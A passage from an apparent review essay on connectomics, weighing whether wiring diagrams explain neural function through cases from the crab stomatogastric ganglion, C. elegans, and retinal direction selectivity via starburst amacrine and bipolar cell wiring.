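Brette's objection is serious for general theories of the cortex but weaker for the retina, where the competing hypotheses are much more specific. Anthony Movshon, Helmstaedter's opponent in 2016, argued that anatomy alone reveals little about function "except in very special cases like the retina", where researchers already understand what the circuit does. The retina is therefore a favourable test for the missing-link view. Failure there would be hard to explain away, though success would not guarantee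 success in the cortex.

### One circuit, several rhythms

The best evidence for the constraint view comes from small animals whose wiring researchers have known for decades. In *From the connectome to brain function*, Bargmann and Marder (2013) asked what else researchers had needed to learn to understand those circuits. Marder's own example is the stomatogastric ganglion of the crab *Cancer borealis*, a cluster of about 27 neurons that drives stomach movements.

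The ganglion produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm has three phases and runs continuously, paced by a group of electrically coupled neurons. The gastric mill rhythm starts and stops depending on signals from outside the ganglion. Many neurons switch between the rhythms, and the two groups into which textbooks sort most of the neurons connect heavily with each other, so the wiring diagram cannot be divided into separate pyloric and gastric circuits.

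Neuromodulators explain much of this flexibility. They are substances, such as dopamine, serotonin and many small proteins called neuropeptides, that change how neurons and synapses behave over seconds to hours. Neurons often release them alongside an ordinary transmitter, but they can spread well beyond the synapse, and some arrive through the circulation, so an electron micrograph does not show which cells they act on. In the crab, every neuron and synapse in the ganglion can be modulated. A synapse visible in the anatomy may have no effect until a modulator strengthens it. Modulators can also make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, silence a whole circuit, or change the circuit's speed and the order in which its cells fire. Bargmann and Marder conclude that the wiring establishes only a set of potential circuits, and that the modulators present at the time determine which of them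 operates.

They make a related point with a simulation of five neurons. One pair alternates quickly, another pair alternates slowly, and the fifth cell, the hub, can join either rhythm. Weakening the electrical connections, the inhibitory synapses onto the hub, or the inhibition within the two pairs switched the hub from one rhythm to the other. An observer who saw the hub switch could not tell from the wiring which of the three had weakened.

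In one experiment, researchers took two living neurons from the ganglion that do not normally connect and used a computer to inject the currents that would flow if each inhibited the other. The cells began to fire in alternation. Changing either the strength of the artificial synapses or the amount of one ion current in the membrane greatly altered the period of the rhythm. In terms of the equation, the researchers varied *g* or *I* while *n* stayed the same. Conversely, Marder's earlier modelling with Astrid Prinz and Dirk Bucher had found that networks with very different values can produce similar activity.

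The crab's ganglion is convincing evidence that wiring does not determine the timing of activity. It is weaker evidence against using wiring to reject mechanisms, because a mechanism that depends on a connection fails if the connection does not exist, whatever the circuit's other parameters are. The ganglion also has more electrical synapses than most vertebrate brain regions and generates its own rhythms, whereas the retina responds mainly to light. Bargmann and Marder argue that the retina still has the same complications, including parallel routes between cells, gap junctions and neuromodulators.

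The missing values may also depend on one another. *What is the value of a scalable, accessible, molecularly...*, a research proposal on Open Philanthropy's website, cites a finding from Marder's laboratory that connected cells in the crab have highly correlated activity in their ion-channel genes, apparently because this keeps the circuit's behaviour stable. If such correlations are common, measuring some of the values would narrow down others. The proposal recommends labelling molecules in the same tissue used to map the connections.

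### The worm with a complete map

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a more direct test of inferring function from wiring. When researchers published the wiring diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986, they knew almost nothing about what most of those neurons did. They used anatomy alone to sort the cells into sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons, and then into 119 types.

A worm backs away from a light touch on the head and speeds forward after a touch on the tail. Researchers soon used the map to find the neurons behind these two responses. They picked candidate neurons from it, killed them with a laser and watched how the worms behaved, and so identified the sensory cells, interneurons and motor neurons that the responses require. Similar work followed on feeding, egg-laying and responses to chemicals. By 2013, more than 60% of the neuron types had a known role in at least one behaviour.

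However, the diagram was a poor guide to which connections mattered, because the most numerous were not the most important. The sensory neurons that detect touch on the tail, called PLM, make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes, PVC, is essential for the response, and PLM connects to it through two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. For touch on the head, the essential link is two gap junctions out of 58 synapses. Bargmann and Marder report the same mismatch wherever researchers have worked out a circuit in the worm, and say that early guesses about the flow of information were largely incorrect.

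Another sensory neuron, ADL, can support opposite behaviours with the same set of connections. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid a pheromone, while its gap junctions promote gathering with other worms, and the context determines which prevails. Because the diagram contains both pathways, more anatomical detail would not reveal the worm's current response.

Movshon took a harsher view in a debate with Seung. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* reports that he said people had built elegant experiments on the worm's map, but that it "by itself has not explained anything". That is fair if explaining means deriving behaviour from the diagram, but it understates how much the map narrowed the search. An experimenter looking for PLM's essential partner could test the 11 classes of neuron it contacts directly, instead of more than 100.

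In a 2013 reply to critics of connectomics, Morgan and Lichtman accepted that wiring maps have limitations but argued that they would reveal essential characteristics of neural circuits that can't be found any other way. The touch circuit partly supports their argument. Killing cells showed which neurons were essential, but without the map nobody would have known the routes between them. Bargmann and Marder agree that identifying neurons and mapping their connections precisely has been very important, not least because it lets different laboratories combine their results. They disagree with the missing-link view about whether inspecting a circuit's anatomy can explain how it works.

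Later experiments have measured what the worm's diagram leaves out. In studies such as Andrew Leifer's, researchers activate individual neurons with light and image how the others respond, which reveals the direction of influence between them (Simons Foundation, 2022). *Structure, function and dynamics of the C. elegans nervous system* reports that this work covered more than 10,000 pairs of neurons. *A functional connectivity atlas of C. elegans measured by neural activation* reports that the effects differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because neurons also signal to each other outside synapses. The measured effects predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

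This is good evidence for the constraint view. But researchers had to assume values for the missing quantities to predict anything from the anatomy, so those assumptions may explain part of the failure.

### Wiring combined with recordings or a task

People who hold the combination view accept most of the crab and worm evidence. They think a wiring diagram rules out so many possibilities that a modest amount of other information can settle what remains.

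One source of that information is a recording from the same tissue. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded calcium signals from about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched films and artificial patterns. They then imaged the same cubic millimetre of its brain with electron microscopes and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. In 1979 Francis Crick had used almost the same dataset, the wiring of a cubic millimetre and the firing of all its neurons, as an example of something it was no use asking for. The combined data showed that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, both within and between visual areas. Neither the wiring nor the recordings could have shown this alone. The correlation doesn't establish that the connections cause the similar responses.

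A study of mating in the worm is a less clear example. Quanta Magazine's *New brain maps can predict behaviors* (2021) describes how researchers recorded the activity of neurons in eight worms and mapped it onto the connectome. The patterns were so consistent that the researchers could predict the behaviour of a ninth worm. Knowable Magazine's *Q&A — Neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman* cites this work against the claim that maps alone reveal little about function. The evidence is weak because the researchers also used recordings, and the consistency of the recorded activity made the prediction possible. Knowable Magazine's other example is more relevant. Researchers used the connections in a region of the fly brain involved in navigation to show how the circuit could perform the necessary calculations, without establishing that it actually works this way.

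The other possible source is an assumption about the circuit's task. Researchers write down a measure of success, such as the amount of information the retina sends to the brain, along with costs, such as the energy used by each electrical impulse. They then search for the values that give the best result on natural images:

best values = those that maximise (average success − cost)

*Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) lists several facts that this approach explains, including why ganglion cells respond to a spot and its surroundings in opposite ways and why they divide into ON and OFF types. The approach explains the full variety of ganglion cells less well. Most of these studies assume that cells add up their inputs almost linearly, but this describes many cells' responses to natural scenes poorly. Adding realistic nonlinear steps introduces so many unknown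 values that many different solutions perform equally well, and the real retina may not be among them.

Models fitted to recordings have the same weakness, because they can reproduce a response while pointing to the wrong mechanism. One deep neural network predicted how ganglion cells respond when a flash is missing from a regular series. Analysis of the network suggested that the response arises where bipolar cells with different timing converge on the same ganglion cell. Later work found that the key component was instead an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use.

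Virgili and Marre propose adding constraints from connectomes to such models, so that fewer incorrect solutions fit. In the case of the skipped flash, a wiring diagram might have shown that an amacrine cell was in a position to contribute. But it would not have shown that the cell's synapses weaken with use, so the modellers would still have needed to measure or fit that property. Jain and Lichtman (2026) nevertheless expect that connectomics and artificial intelligence will together enable sophisticated simulations and predictive models of circuits.

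Assuming a task also makes the purpose of a response, one of the three questions about function, an input to the model, so the model cannot be independent evidence for that purpose. The assumption may also be wrong even if it seems obvious. For example, it seemed obvious that mice need direction selectivity to hunt, but this turned out to be wrong.

### Where the views part

The three views give different answers to four questions.

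| Question | Missing link | Constraint | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can wiring choose between mechanisms? | Yes, when they predict different connections | It can exclude some, but several usually remain | Yes, if recordings or a task can separate those that remain |
| Can it predict responses that nobody has recorded? | Often, from a cell's inputs | Not reliably | Yes, with a model fitted to other cells or to a task |
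| How much do the missing quantities matter? | Less than the connections | As much as the connections, and they change over time | A great deal, but wiring makes them easier to estimate |
| Can models supply them? | Many questions do not require them | Models find only one of many possible sets | Yes, well enough to make useful predictions |

On mechanism, the strongest support for the missing-link view would be a case in which physiologists had failed to choose between two explanations, a map contradicted one, and later recordings agreed with the other. Support for the constraint view would come from recordings that overturned a mechanism inferred from wiring, or from a complete map that was compatible with both explanations. Missing connections should count for more than existing ones, because a missing connection rules out any mechanism that requires it, while an existing one may be silent,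 as in the crab.

For a fair test of prediction, researchers must publish the expected response before anyone records it, in enough detail that it could be wrong. They should also not have been able to guess it from evidence that is easier to get. A light microscope can already show a ganglion cell's shape and the depth of its dendrites, so researchers should credit a wiring diagram only for what it adds to this information.

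It is easiest to judge how much the missing quantities matter when the wiring stays fixed and something else changes, such as the light level or the amount of a neuromodulator. The missing-link view largely holds if a cell's responses become stronger or weaker but its preferences stay the same. If the cell starts to prefer a different stimulus, however, an account based on connections alone cannot be complete.

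The most informative test for models is to compare a network that has the real wiring with an otherwise identical one whose connections are shuffled or estimated from Peters' rule. If the combination view is right, the network with the real wiring will do better on cells and stimuli that were not used in the fitting. Researchers should also fit the same model many times from different starting values. Having many solutions is a problem only if they give different predictions for an unrecorded cell. In that case, the wiring and the task together do not determine what the cell does, and researchers have to record from it.

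## How starburst cells connect to direction-selective ganglion cells

Wiring evidence in the retina has been most clearly successful in explaining how starburst cells inhibit direction-selective ganglion cells. Before 2011, physiologists knew this inhibition was lopsided but disagreed about why, and most of the answer came from electron microscopy.

### What recordings had left open

Barlow and Levick thought their cells stayed quiet during null-direction motion because inhibition spread ahead of the moving object and cancelled the excitation it would have caused. Later recordings supported this explanation. *New directions in retinal research* (Taylor and Vaney, 2003) describes simultaneous recordings from a starburst cell and a ganglion cell. The inhibition came from starburst cells on the ganglion cell's null side, which is the side an object moving in the null direction arrives from,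 and not from those on its preferred side. For a ganglion cell that prefers leftward motion, the null direction is rightward and the null side is the left.

An electrode in the ganglion cell measures the combined effect of all the synapses from a starburst cell. A starburst cell on the null side might make more synapses than one on the preferred side (a larger *n* in the equation for a neuron's voltage), or the same number of stronger ones (a larger *g*).

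Physiologists also didn't know what determined where the synapses formed. One possibility was the position of the starburst cell's body, and another was the direction each dendrite pointed. The two are hard to separate because a starburst cell to the left of a ganglion cell reaches it mainly with its right-pointing dendrites.

Some light microscope studies had found more close approaches from starburst cells on the null side, while others had found no difference. Earlier electron microscopy had covered too little tissue to follow both kinds of cell. Even with a perfect reconstruction, anatomists could not have told from a direction-selective ganglion cell's shape which direction it prefers.

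### Recording first, then cutting

Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011), in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*, solved this problem by recording from the tissue before they cut it. They filled cells in a mouse retina with a calcium indicator and recorded their responses to bright bars moving in eight directions. Among 634 cell bodies in a square 300 micrometres wide, they found 25 ON-OFF direction-selective ganglion cells, whose preferred directions fell into four groups 90 degrees apart.

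They then fixed the retina and imaged it with a block-face electron microscope, producing the volume e2198 that Eyewire's players later worked on. A Y-shaped blood vessel visible in both sets of images helped the researchers match each recorded cell to its body in the electron micrographs.

Briggman and colleagues traced the dendrites of six of the 25 ganglion cells, including at least one from each group. Starburst dendrites release transmitter from swellings called varicosities, which wrap around the dendrite they contact. To find starburst cells, they picked 24 such contacts on the ganglion cells and followed each one back to a cell body. All 24 cells were starburst cells, about 11% of those in the volume.

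Because the stain in e2198 hid the vesicles that normally mark a synapse, the researchers identified synapses by the shape of the contact. They inspected all 9,260 places where the skeletons of a starburst cell and a ganglion cell came within 1.5 micrometres of each other. They counted 831 as synapses because a varicosity on the starburst dendrite touched the ganglion cell. They classed another 2,650 as incidental because only a thin stretch of the dendrite touched it.

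They checked this rule in a second mouse retina, prepared with a conventional stain. All 43 wrapped contacts they inspected had the internal structure of a synapse, and they saw no such structure at incidental contacts. For this pair of cell types, the shape of the varicosity is much more reliable evidence of a synapse than contact area, because it separates synapses from incidental contacts.

The images also suggested why light microscopy had failed. In some places, a thin sheet of glia separated a varicosity from a ganglion cell dendrite only tens of nanometres away. A light microscope would probably have shown the two touching.

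### The antiparallel rule

For each of the 831 synapses, Briggman and colleagues drew a line from the starburst cell's body to the synapse and measured the angle between that line and the ganglion cell's preferred direction. The angles clustered near 180 degrees, with a mean of 165 and a standard deviation of 52, whereas they would have been spread evenly if starburst dendrites connected to whatever lay within reach. A starburst dendrite mostly contacts ganglion cells that prefer the direction opposite to the one it points in, an arrangement known as antiparallel wiring.

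The same pattern appeared within single starburst cells. Branches pointing north (a label for one of the four directions) mostly made synapses with a ganglion cell that preferred southward motion. They largely avoided the cells that preferred east and west despite overlapping extensively with those cells' dendrites, which strongly violates Peters' rule. The antiparallel pattern has exceptions, especially among branches that point between two of the four directions.

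The researchers separated the effect of cell body position from that of dendrite direction by looking at starburst cells that lay off to one side. Suppose a ganglion cell's null direction is rightward and a starburst cell lies directly above it. If only the position of the cell body mattered, the synapses would be divided evenly between dendrites pointing down and to the right and those pointing down and to the left, whereas if dendrite direction mattered, the right-leaning dendrites would have more. For starburst cells in roughly this position, 75% of the synapses were on dendrites that leaned towards the null direction, and the average lean was 24 degrees. The bias disappeared when the researchers included incidental contacts, so it did not arise from where the dendrites happened to run.

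Since each starburst dendrite responds best to outward motion, the rule explains the ganglion cell's preference. A ganglion cell that prefers leftward motion, for example, receives most of its inhibition from dendrites that point right. An object moving right travels outwards along those dendrites and excites them strongly. They release GABA, which cancels the excitation from bipolar cells, so the ganglion cell does not fire. An object moving left travels along the same dendrites from tip to cell body, so they release little GABA and the ganglion cell fires.

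The size of the effect depends on two asymmetries. Let *n*ᴿ and *n*ᴸ be the numbers of synapses from right-pointing and left-pointing dendrites, *a* the inhibition from one synapse when motion runs outwards along its dendrite, and *b* the inhibition when motion runs inwards. Then:

inhibition during rightward motion = *n*ᴿ*a* + *n*ᴸ*b*

inhibition during leftward motion = *n*ᴿ*b* + *n*ᴸ*a*

difference = (*n*ᴿ − *n*ᴸ)(*a* − *b*)

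The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when either asymmetry is missing.

| Case | *n*ᴿ, *n*ᴸ | *a*, *b* | Inhibition, rightward | Inhibition, leftward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both asymmetries | 9, 1 | 1, 0.2 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Equal wiring | 5, 5 | 1, 0.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Starburst dendrites not selective | 9, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 6 | 6 |

If the bipolar cells supply 9 units of excitation for motion in either direction, the ganglion cell in the first row fires for leftward motion but not rightward. In the other two rows, it responds equally to both. A map of the synapses gives only the first bracket in the formula. The second came from calcium measurements inside starburst dendrites nine years earlier.

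The starburst cells' synapses were spread over the ganglion cell's whole dendritic tree, not just its null side. This fits the cell's ability to respond to very small movements, because each part of the tree receives inhibition with the right directional preference.

### Which models survived

The result favoured Barlow and Levick's account, in which inhibition vetoes the response to null-direction motion. Briggman and colleagues thought it was also consistent with a more specific version, in which inhibition stops the ganglion cell's dendrites from starting their own electrical impulses.

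The wiring map contradicted the idea that the circuit is structurally symmetrical and gets its selectivity only from unequal synaptic strengths. Starburst cells within 45 degrees of the null side made 524 synapses, and those within 45 degrees of the preferred side made 41. The true imbalance may be smaller than this ratio of almost 13 to 1, because the researchers found their starburst cells by tracing back from synapses, which favours cells with many connections. But individual starburst cells also connected to some ganglion cells and not others, which is harder to attribute to sampling.

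Cell-body position also does not fully explain the wiring. A developmental mechanism that only matches one cell type to another cannot fully explain it either, because different branches of the same starburst cell connect to different partners. The mechanism that guides the synapses must depend on the direction or activity of the individual branch.

In a third model, called "push–pull", starburst cells inhibit the ganglion cell with GABA during null-direction motion and excite it with acetylcholine during preferred-direction motion. The excitation would have to come from dendrites that point in the preferred direction, but these made very few synapses onto ganglion cells, so Briggman and colleagues argued against this model. They left open another form of push–pull, in which starburst cells act on the bipolar cells' terminals.

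### How much of the credit belongs to the map

Two other groups reported the functional asymmetry at almost the same time, while studying how it develops. In *Development of asymmetric inhibition underlying direction selectivity in the retina*, Wei, Hamby and colleagues (2010) found that in the first week after birth, starburst cells on both sides of a ganglion cell inhibited it equally. By the end of the second week, the connections from the null side had become much stronger, while those from the preferred side had not changed.

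In *Spatially asymmetric reorganization of inhibition establishes a motion-sensitive circuit* (2011), Yonehara, Balint and colleagues used an introduced protein to make starburst cells sensitive to light, then stimulated them at different positions while recording from one type of direction-selective ganglion cell. The inhibitory input from starburst cells became asymmetric within two days, while their excitatory input remained much more even.

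These experiments showed when the asymmetry arose, but not whether null-side cells had gained synapses or strengthened existing ones. The electron micrographs showed more null-side synapses but not how strong they were, so those synapses might also have been stronger.

Morrie and Feller (2015), in *An Asymmetric Increase in Inhibitory Synapse Number...*, addressed this by recording from pairs of cells in a solution containing strontium instead of calcium. Strontium makes a stimulated cell release its packets of transmitter one by one over a longer period, so the response to each packet can be measured. These responses would be larger if each synapse were stronger on the receiving side, and more frequent if there were more synapses or if each released packets more readily.

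At about two weeks of age, events from null-side starburst cells were roughly three times as frequent as those from preferred-side cells. They also tended to be slightly larger, but not significantly so. The researchers then stimulated the starburst cells twice in quick succession. Synapses that release transmitter readily tend to have less left for the second response, but the response declined equally for both sides. A difference in the number of synapses was therefore the best explanation.

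One of their exceptions was a starburst cell on the preferred side that produced events at a high rate. It was the only cell in the study less than 50 micrometres from its partner, close enough for its null-pointing dendrites to overlap widely with the ganglion cell. The antiparallel rule predicts a strong connection in this case, whereas a rule based on the side of the cell body predicts a weak one.

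This comes close to the test that would most favour the missing-link view, because later recordings agreed with the explanation the reconstruction supported. But the 2015 recordings also show that physiology could have answered the question about synapse number without electron microscopy. The map's more distinctive contribution was evidence for the role of dendrite direction, for which Morrie and Feller had only indirect evidence from the timing of events and the one exceptional pair.

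The map also depended on recordings at almost every step. Calcium imaging identified the ganglion cells and their preferred directions, and earlier work had established that starburst dendrites are direction-selective. Briggman and colleagues assumed that the synapses were inhibitory because paired recordings and drugs that block GABA had indicated that they were. Without this information, they could not have told which direction of motion the ordered pattern of contacts suppressed.

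Researchers worked out how starburst cells connect to direction-selective ganglion cells by tracing six chosen ganglion cells and 24 starburst cells in a volume that contained hundreds of other neurons. They needed a large volume and sharp images, but not a dense reconstruction, in which every neuron is traced.

Once established, the rule reduced the need for recordings. In *Rapid multi-directed cholinergic transmission in the central nervous system*, Sethuramanujam, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 82 starburst cells and parts of 32 ON-OFF ganglion cells from a different volume. They sorted the ganglion cells into the four expected groups by the directions of the starburst dendrites that contacted them. This method predicts function from wiring, but it applies only to cells already known to follow the rule.

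Mutant mice with altered wiring provide a further test. These mice have abnormal spontaneous activity early in life and lose direction selectivity for horizontal motion. Bistrong and colleagues traced the loss to the starburst connections, finding that ganglion cells for horizontal motion receive fewer connections from null-pointing starburst dendrites. A model based on the measured inputs suggested that this change was large enough to explain the weaker tuning. Cells for vertical motion kept their asymmetric inhibition.

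J-type ganglion cells prefer upward motion, but their dendrites lie mostly at a different depth from those of starburst cells. Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric connections with starburst amacrine cells...*, found that starburst cells nevertheless supply these cells with direction-selective inhibition, also through asymmetric connections. Overlap in depth is therefore a poor guide to which cells connect, since starburst cells form synapses with some dendrites they barely meet and not with others within easy reach.

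### Selectivity without selective starburst dendrites

On the standard account, a ganglion cell "inherits" its selectivity from starburst dendrites, to use the term from Eyewire's wiki. The formula above then implies that if *a* equals *b*, the ganglion cell should lose its preference, however asymmetric the wiring is.

Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019), in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, tested this in mice. They removed a GABA receptor that starburst cells need to inhibit each other, blocked the input from bipolar cells with drugs, and drove the starburst cells directly with a light-sensitive protein. They measured the inhibition arriving at ganglion cells on a scale from 0 (the same for every direction) to 1 (strongly tuned). The value was 0.33 in normal mice and 0.28 when only the receptor was missing. With all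 three changes combined it fell to 0.07, which means starburst output had become almost the same for every direction.

The ganglion cells remained direction-selective. In seven cells, the preferred direction and sharpness of tuning were similar to those under normal stimulation, but the responses were shorter.

Hanson and colleagues attributed the remaining selectivity to timing. A ganglion cell receives GABA mainly from starburst cells on its null side, but acetylcholine from starburst cells all around it. For a cell that prefers leftward motion, an object moving left arrives from the right, where starburst cells supply acetylcholine but little GABA, so excitation begins before inhibition. An object moving right first reaches the starburst cells on the left, which supply both transmitters, so inhibition arrives in time to cancel the excitation. The total amount of inhibition can be the same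 in both cases.

The same pattern of delays appeared in normal retinas stimulated through the photoreceptors. A drug that blocks acetylcholine receptors delayed the excitation by about 26 milliseconds for every direction of motion and largely removed its head start in the preferred direction. Across a range of speeds, the head start corresponded to a fixed distance of about 30 micrometres, as expected if it comes from the layout of the cells.

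Timing seems to matter most at the start of a response. In normal ganglion cells, the first spikes were more sharply tuned than those at the peak, but the direction they indicated varied more from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 16 degrees compared with 8 at the peak. In a simulated ganglion cell, differences in timing alone produced sharp tuning, while differences in the amount of inhibition alone produced broader tuning and eliminated the early spikes.

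The experiment shows that timing can be enough to produce direction selectivity, but not how much it contributes in ordinary vision. The starburst cells were responding to very bright light through an artificial protein, with the bipolar input blocked. Many earlier studies had also found that direction selectivity persists when acetylcholine's receptors are blocked in an otherwise intact retina. Hanson and colleagues reply that this is expected if either mechanism can work without the other.

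Their result weakens the idea of inheritance more than it weakens the antiparallel rule. Both mechanisms need GABA to come mainly from one side, so the asymmetry found in 2011 is still essential. The formula leaves out the order in which signals arrive. That order depends on acetylcholine, whose connections the electron micrographs had not explained.

### Excitation that reaches beyond the synapse

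Starburst cells on every side of a ganglion cell excite it with acetylcholine, yet nearly all the visible synapses come from the null side. Sethuramanujam and colleagues examined the surroundings of 191 of these synapses on six ganglion cells, in a volume stained to show synaptic structure. In nearly a third of cases, the varicosity that formed the synapse also touched a second direction-selective ganglion cell, and in 77% a second one lay within 2 micrometres. The second cell could prefer almost any direction. These extra contacts had none of the visible features of a synapse.

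Recordings showed that acetylcholine nevertheless acts there. Some of the small, spontaneous currents caused by acetylcholine occurred in two neighbouring ganglion cells within about a millisecond of each other, which suggests that one packet of transmitter had reached both. The strength of this coincidence matched the fraction of the two cells' dendrites that lay within 1 micrometre of each other. Inhibitory currents did not coincide in this way, so GABA appears to stay at the synapse. Stimulating single starburst cells on the preferred and null sides evoked individual acetylcholine events of similar size, speed and frequency.

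Sethuramanujam and colleagues also used a fluorescent sensor to track acetylcholine during motion. At 723 small sites on the dendrites of three ganglion cells, the signal was tuned to direction, but the preferred directions varied from site to site and were unrelated to the ganglion cell's own. Averaged over the whole cell, the excitation had no preferred direction. They suggest that the excitation still helps locally, because GABA from the same varicosity cancels acetylcholine at sites tuned to the null direction and leaves it unopposed elsewhere.

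This evidence weakens the anatomical argument against push–pull. Briggman and colleagues had inferred from the scarcity of synapses that starburst dendrites on the preferred side could not supply the excitation, though they allowed that acetylcholine might spread beyond the synapse. It does spread, so a missing synapse does not rule out a cholinergic connection. The case against stronger cholinergic excitation in the preferred direction now rests on the sensor measurements, which cover few cells and not every type. Some electrode recordings had found stronger cholinergic excitation in that direction, but Hanson and colleagues warn that changes in inhibition can distort those measurements.

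## A mechanism for motion detection inferred from wiring

The antiparallel rule explains how ganglion cells prefer one direction, but it mostly relies on starburst dendrites that already prefer outward motion. When the rule was published in 2011, researchers still disagreed about what caused that outward preference.

Several experiments suggested that the directional preference of starburst cells comes from excitation. Hausselt and colleagues had found that the preference survives when drugs block inhibition. Oesch and Taylor (2010), in *Tetrodotoxin-Resistant Sodium Channels Contribute to Directional Responses in Starburst Amacrine Cells*, found that the excitatory currents in starburst cells depended on the direction of motion, even with GABA receptors blocked. Stimuli that produced strong directional signals in ganglion cells caused no significant inhibition in the starburst cells.

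With inhibition blocked, a starburst cell's remaining input comes from bipolar cells, and imaging had found no directional preference in them. (Later imaging in *Center-surround interactions underlie bipolar cell motion sensitivity in the mouse retina* complicated this by showing that some bipolar cells released more glutamate when a small object started moving close to them.) The dendrite therefore seemed to compute direction from inputs that carried no directional information. It could do so if its inputs came from different places and some signals were delayed. Researchers disagreed about whether the delay arose before the synapse, in the bipolar cells, or after it, in the dendrite.

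### A delay along the dendrite

In the older explanation, the delay arises in the dendrite. Starburst cells release transmitter near the tips of their dendrites, so a signal that enters near the cell body has farther to travel than one that enters near the tip. An object moving outwards excites the inner input first, and that signal reaches the tip just as the object excites the outer input, so the two add up. When the object moves inwards, the outer signal has faded at the tip by the time the inner one arrives. *Direction selectivity in a model of the starburst amacrine cell* (2004) explored this by simulating a cell with a realistic shape and a passive membrane, meaning one without voltage-gated channels.

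If conduction along the dendrite were the only source of delay, it would have the opposite effect at the cell body, where the voltage would be larger for inward motion. The signal from the outer input has farther to travel to the cell body, so the two signals coincide there when the object moves inwards.

A bar that sweeps across the whole cell is a poor test of this, because it moves outwards along some dendrites and inwards along others, and their signals tend to cancel at the cell body. Hausselt and colleagues avoided this problem by using expanding and contracting rings. In 26 cells, the peak voltage at the cell body was on average 1.4 millivolts higher for expanding rings than for contracting ones, the opposite of what the passive models predicted. They also criticised these models for producing directional differences that were small and too sensitive to details of the stimulus, whereas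 ganglion cells detect direction over a wide range of speeds and contrasts.

In the 2014 Eyewire study, Kim and colleagues called the conflict with cell-body recordings a major weakness of the dendritic explanation. The conflict is strong evidence against a passive dendrite, but they accepted that the explanation might still hold if voltage-gated channels are involved.

Hausselt and colleagues had already simulated an active version. They divided a dendrite into an inner and an outer compartment with identical voltage-gated channels, and made the outer one slightly more depolarised at rest. The outer compartment's response was about 8.5 times larger for outward than for inward motion. The inner compartment also preferred outward motion, by a factor of 1.3, which agrees with the recordings. When both compartments had the same resting voltage, they preferred opposite directions. This mechanism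 needs no special arrangement of bipolar cells, so the recordings that contradict the passive model are not enough to show that the delay lies before the synapse.

### Slow inputs near the cell body, fast ones farther out

Kim and colleagues proposed that the bipolar cells supply the delay, since some types respond later than others. If the slower types contact the dendrite near the cell body and the faster types contact it farther out, outward motion will excite the slow cells first and their signals will arrive together with those of the fast cells. This space-time wiring hypothesis could be tested against the anatomy, and would have been wrong if the types were evenly mixed along the dendrite or arranged the other way round.

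To test it, they used the 195 OFF bipolar axons and 79 OFF starburst cells from e2198. They sorted the axons by depth, thickness and volume into 41 of type 1, 56 of type 2, 29 of type 3a, 35 of type 3b and 34 of type 4. They then measured the contact area between every bipolar cell and every starburst cell. Types 2 and 3a had more contact with the starburst cells than the other types.

Kim and colleagues then grouped the pairs of cells by the distance between the bipolar axon and the starburst cell body. Raw contact area would have been misleading because starburst dendrites branch as they spread, so the surface available to touch changes with distance and peaks at about 80 micrometres. They therefore calculated the percentage of the available starburst surface that each bipolar cell type covered. Type 2 covered more of it close to the cell body, and type 3a covered more of it far away.

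The images did not show which type was slower, so Kim and colleagues relied on two sets of recordings from other laboratories. *Spikes in mammalian bipolar cells support temporal layering of the inner retina* (2013) measured calcium inside the axon terminals, and a second study measured the glutamate around them. Together, the recordings indicated that type 2 lags type 3a by 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is the order the hypothesis requires.

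### Why depth was not enough

The pattern might have a simpler explanation, because type 3a ends deeper in the inner plexiform layer (farther from the photoreceptors) than type 2. Kim and colleagues suspected that starburst dendrites run deeper as they extend outwards, passing from the depth where type 2 ends to the depth where type 3a ends. They found that after dropping steeply at first, the dendrites continued to descend slightly between 20 and 80 micrometres from the cell body. The slope was too small to see in a single dendrite, and they could detect it only by averaging many.

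They then calculated how much contact depth alone would produce. This is a version of Peters' rule, with overlap in depth in place of overlap in space:

φ(*r*) = σ × ∫ ρ(*r*, *z*) *s*(*z*) d*z* ÷ ∫ ρ(*r*, *z*) d*z*

Here φ(*r*) is the predicted fraction of starburst surface that a bipolar type touches at distance *r* from the starburst cell body. The density of starburst surface at that distance and at depth *z* is ρ(*r*, *z*). Each bipolar axon of the type has an amount *s*(*z*) of surface at depth *z*, and σ is the number of such axons per unit area of retina. The formula assumes that the two kinds of cell touch only by chance.

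The prediction failed in several ways. Contact with type 2 fell more steeply with distance than the slight tilt could explain. Types 3a, 3b and 4 occupy the same depths, yet type 3a made much more contact than the other two. Contact with type 3a also dropped sharply near the tips of the starburst dendrites, where the depth no longer changes, so the formula predicts no drop. Some starburst dendrites passed straight through the branches of a type 2 or type 3a axon without touching it.

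The error for type 4 would have affected the conclusion about function. Overlap in depth predicts strong input from type 4 to the outer part of the dendrite, and type 4 responds later than type 2. Putting the slower input farther out would favour inward motion, the opposite of what starburst dendrites prefer. Using electron micrographs avoided this error, which depth measurements from a light microscope would have produced.

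### How the arrangement could detect motion

Suppose a type 2 cell contacts a starburst dendrite at one point and a type 3a cell contacts it 50 micrometres farther out. Call this distance Δ*x*. Let type 2 lag type 3a by 75 milliseconds (τ), the middle of the borrowed range. An object moving at speed *v* takes a time Δ*x*/*v* to travel from one contact to the other, so the interval between the two signals is:

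outward motion: |Δ*x*/*v* − τ|

inward motion: Δ*x*/*v* + τ

At about 0.67 millimetres per second, the object takes 75 milliseconds to travel between the two cells. When it moves outwards, it reaches the type 2 cell first, but that cell's signal lags by 75 milliseconds and so coincides with the type 3a cell's signal. When the object moves inwards, it reaches the type 3a cell first, and the type 2 cell's signal comes 150 milliseconds after the type 3a cell's because the lag adds to the travel time.

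| Speed (mm/s) | Travel time (ms) | Interval, outward (ms) | Interval, inward (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 250 | 175 | 325 |
| 0.67 | 75 | 0 | 150 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 65 | 85 |

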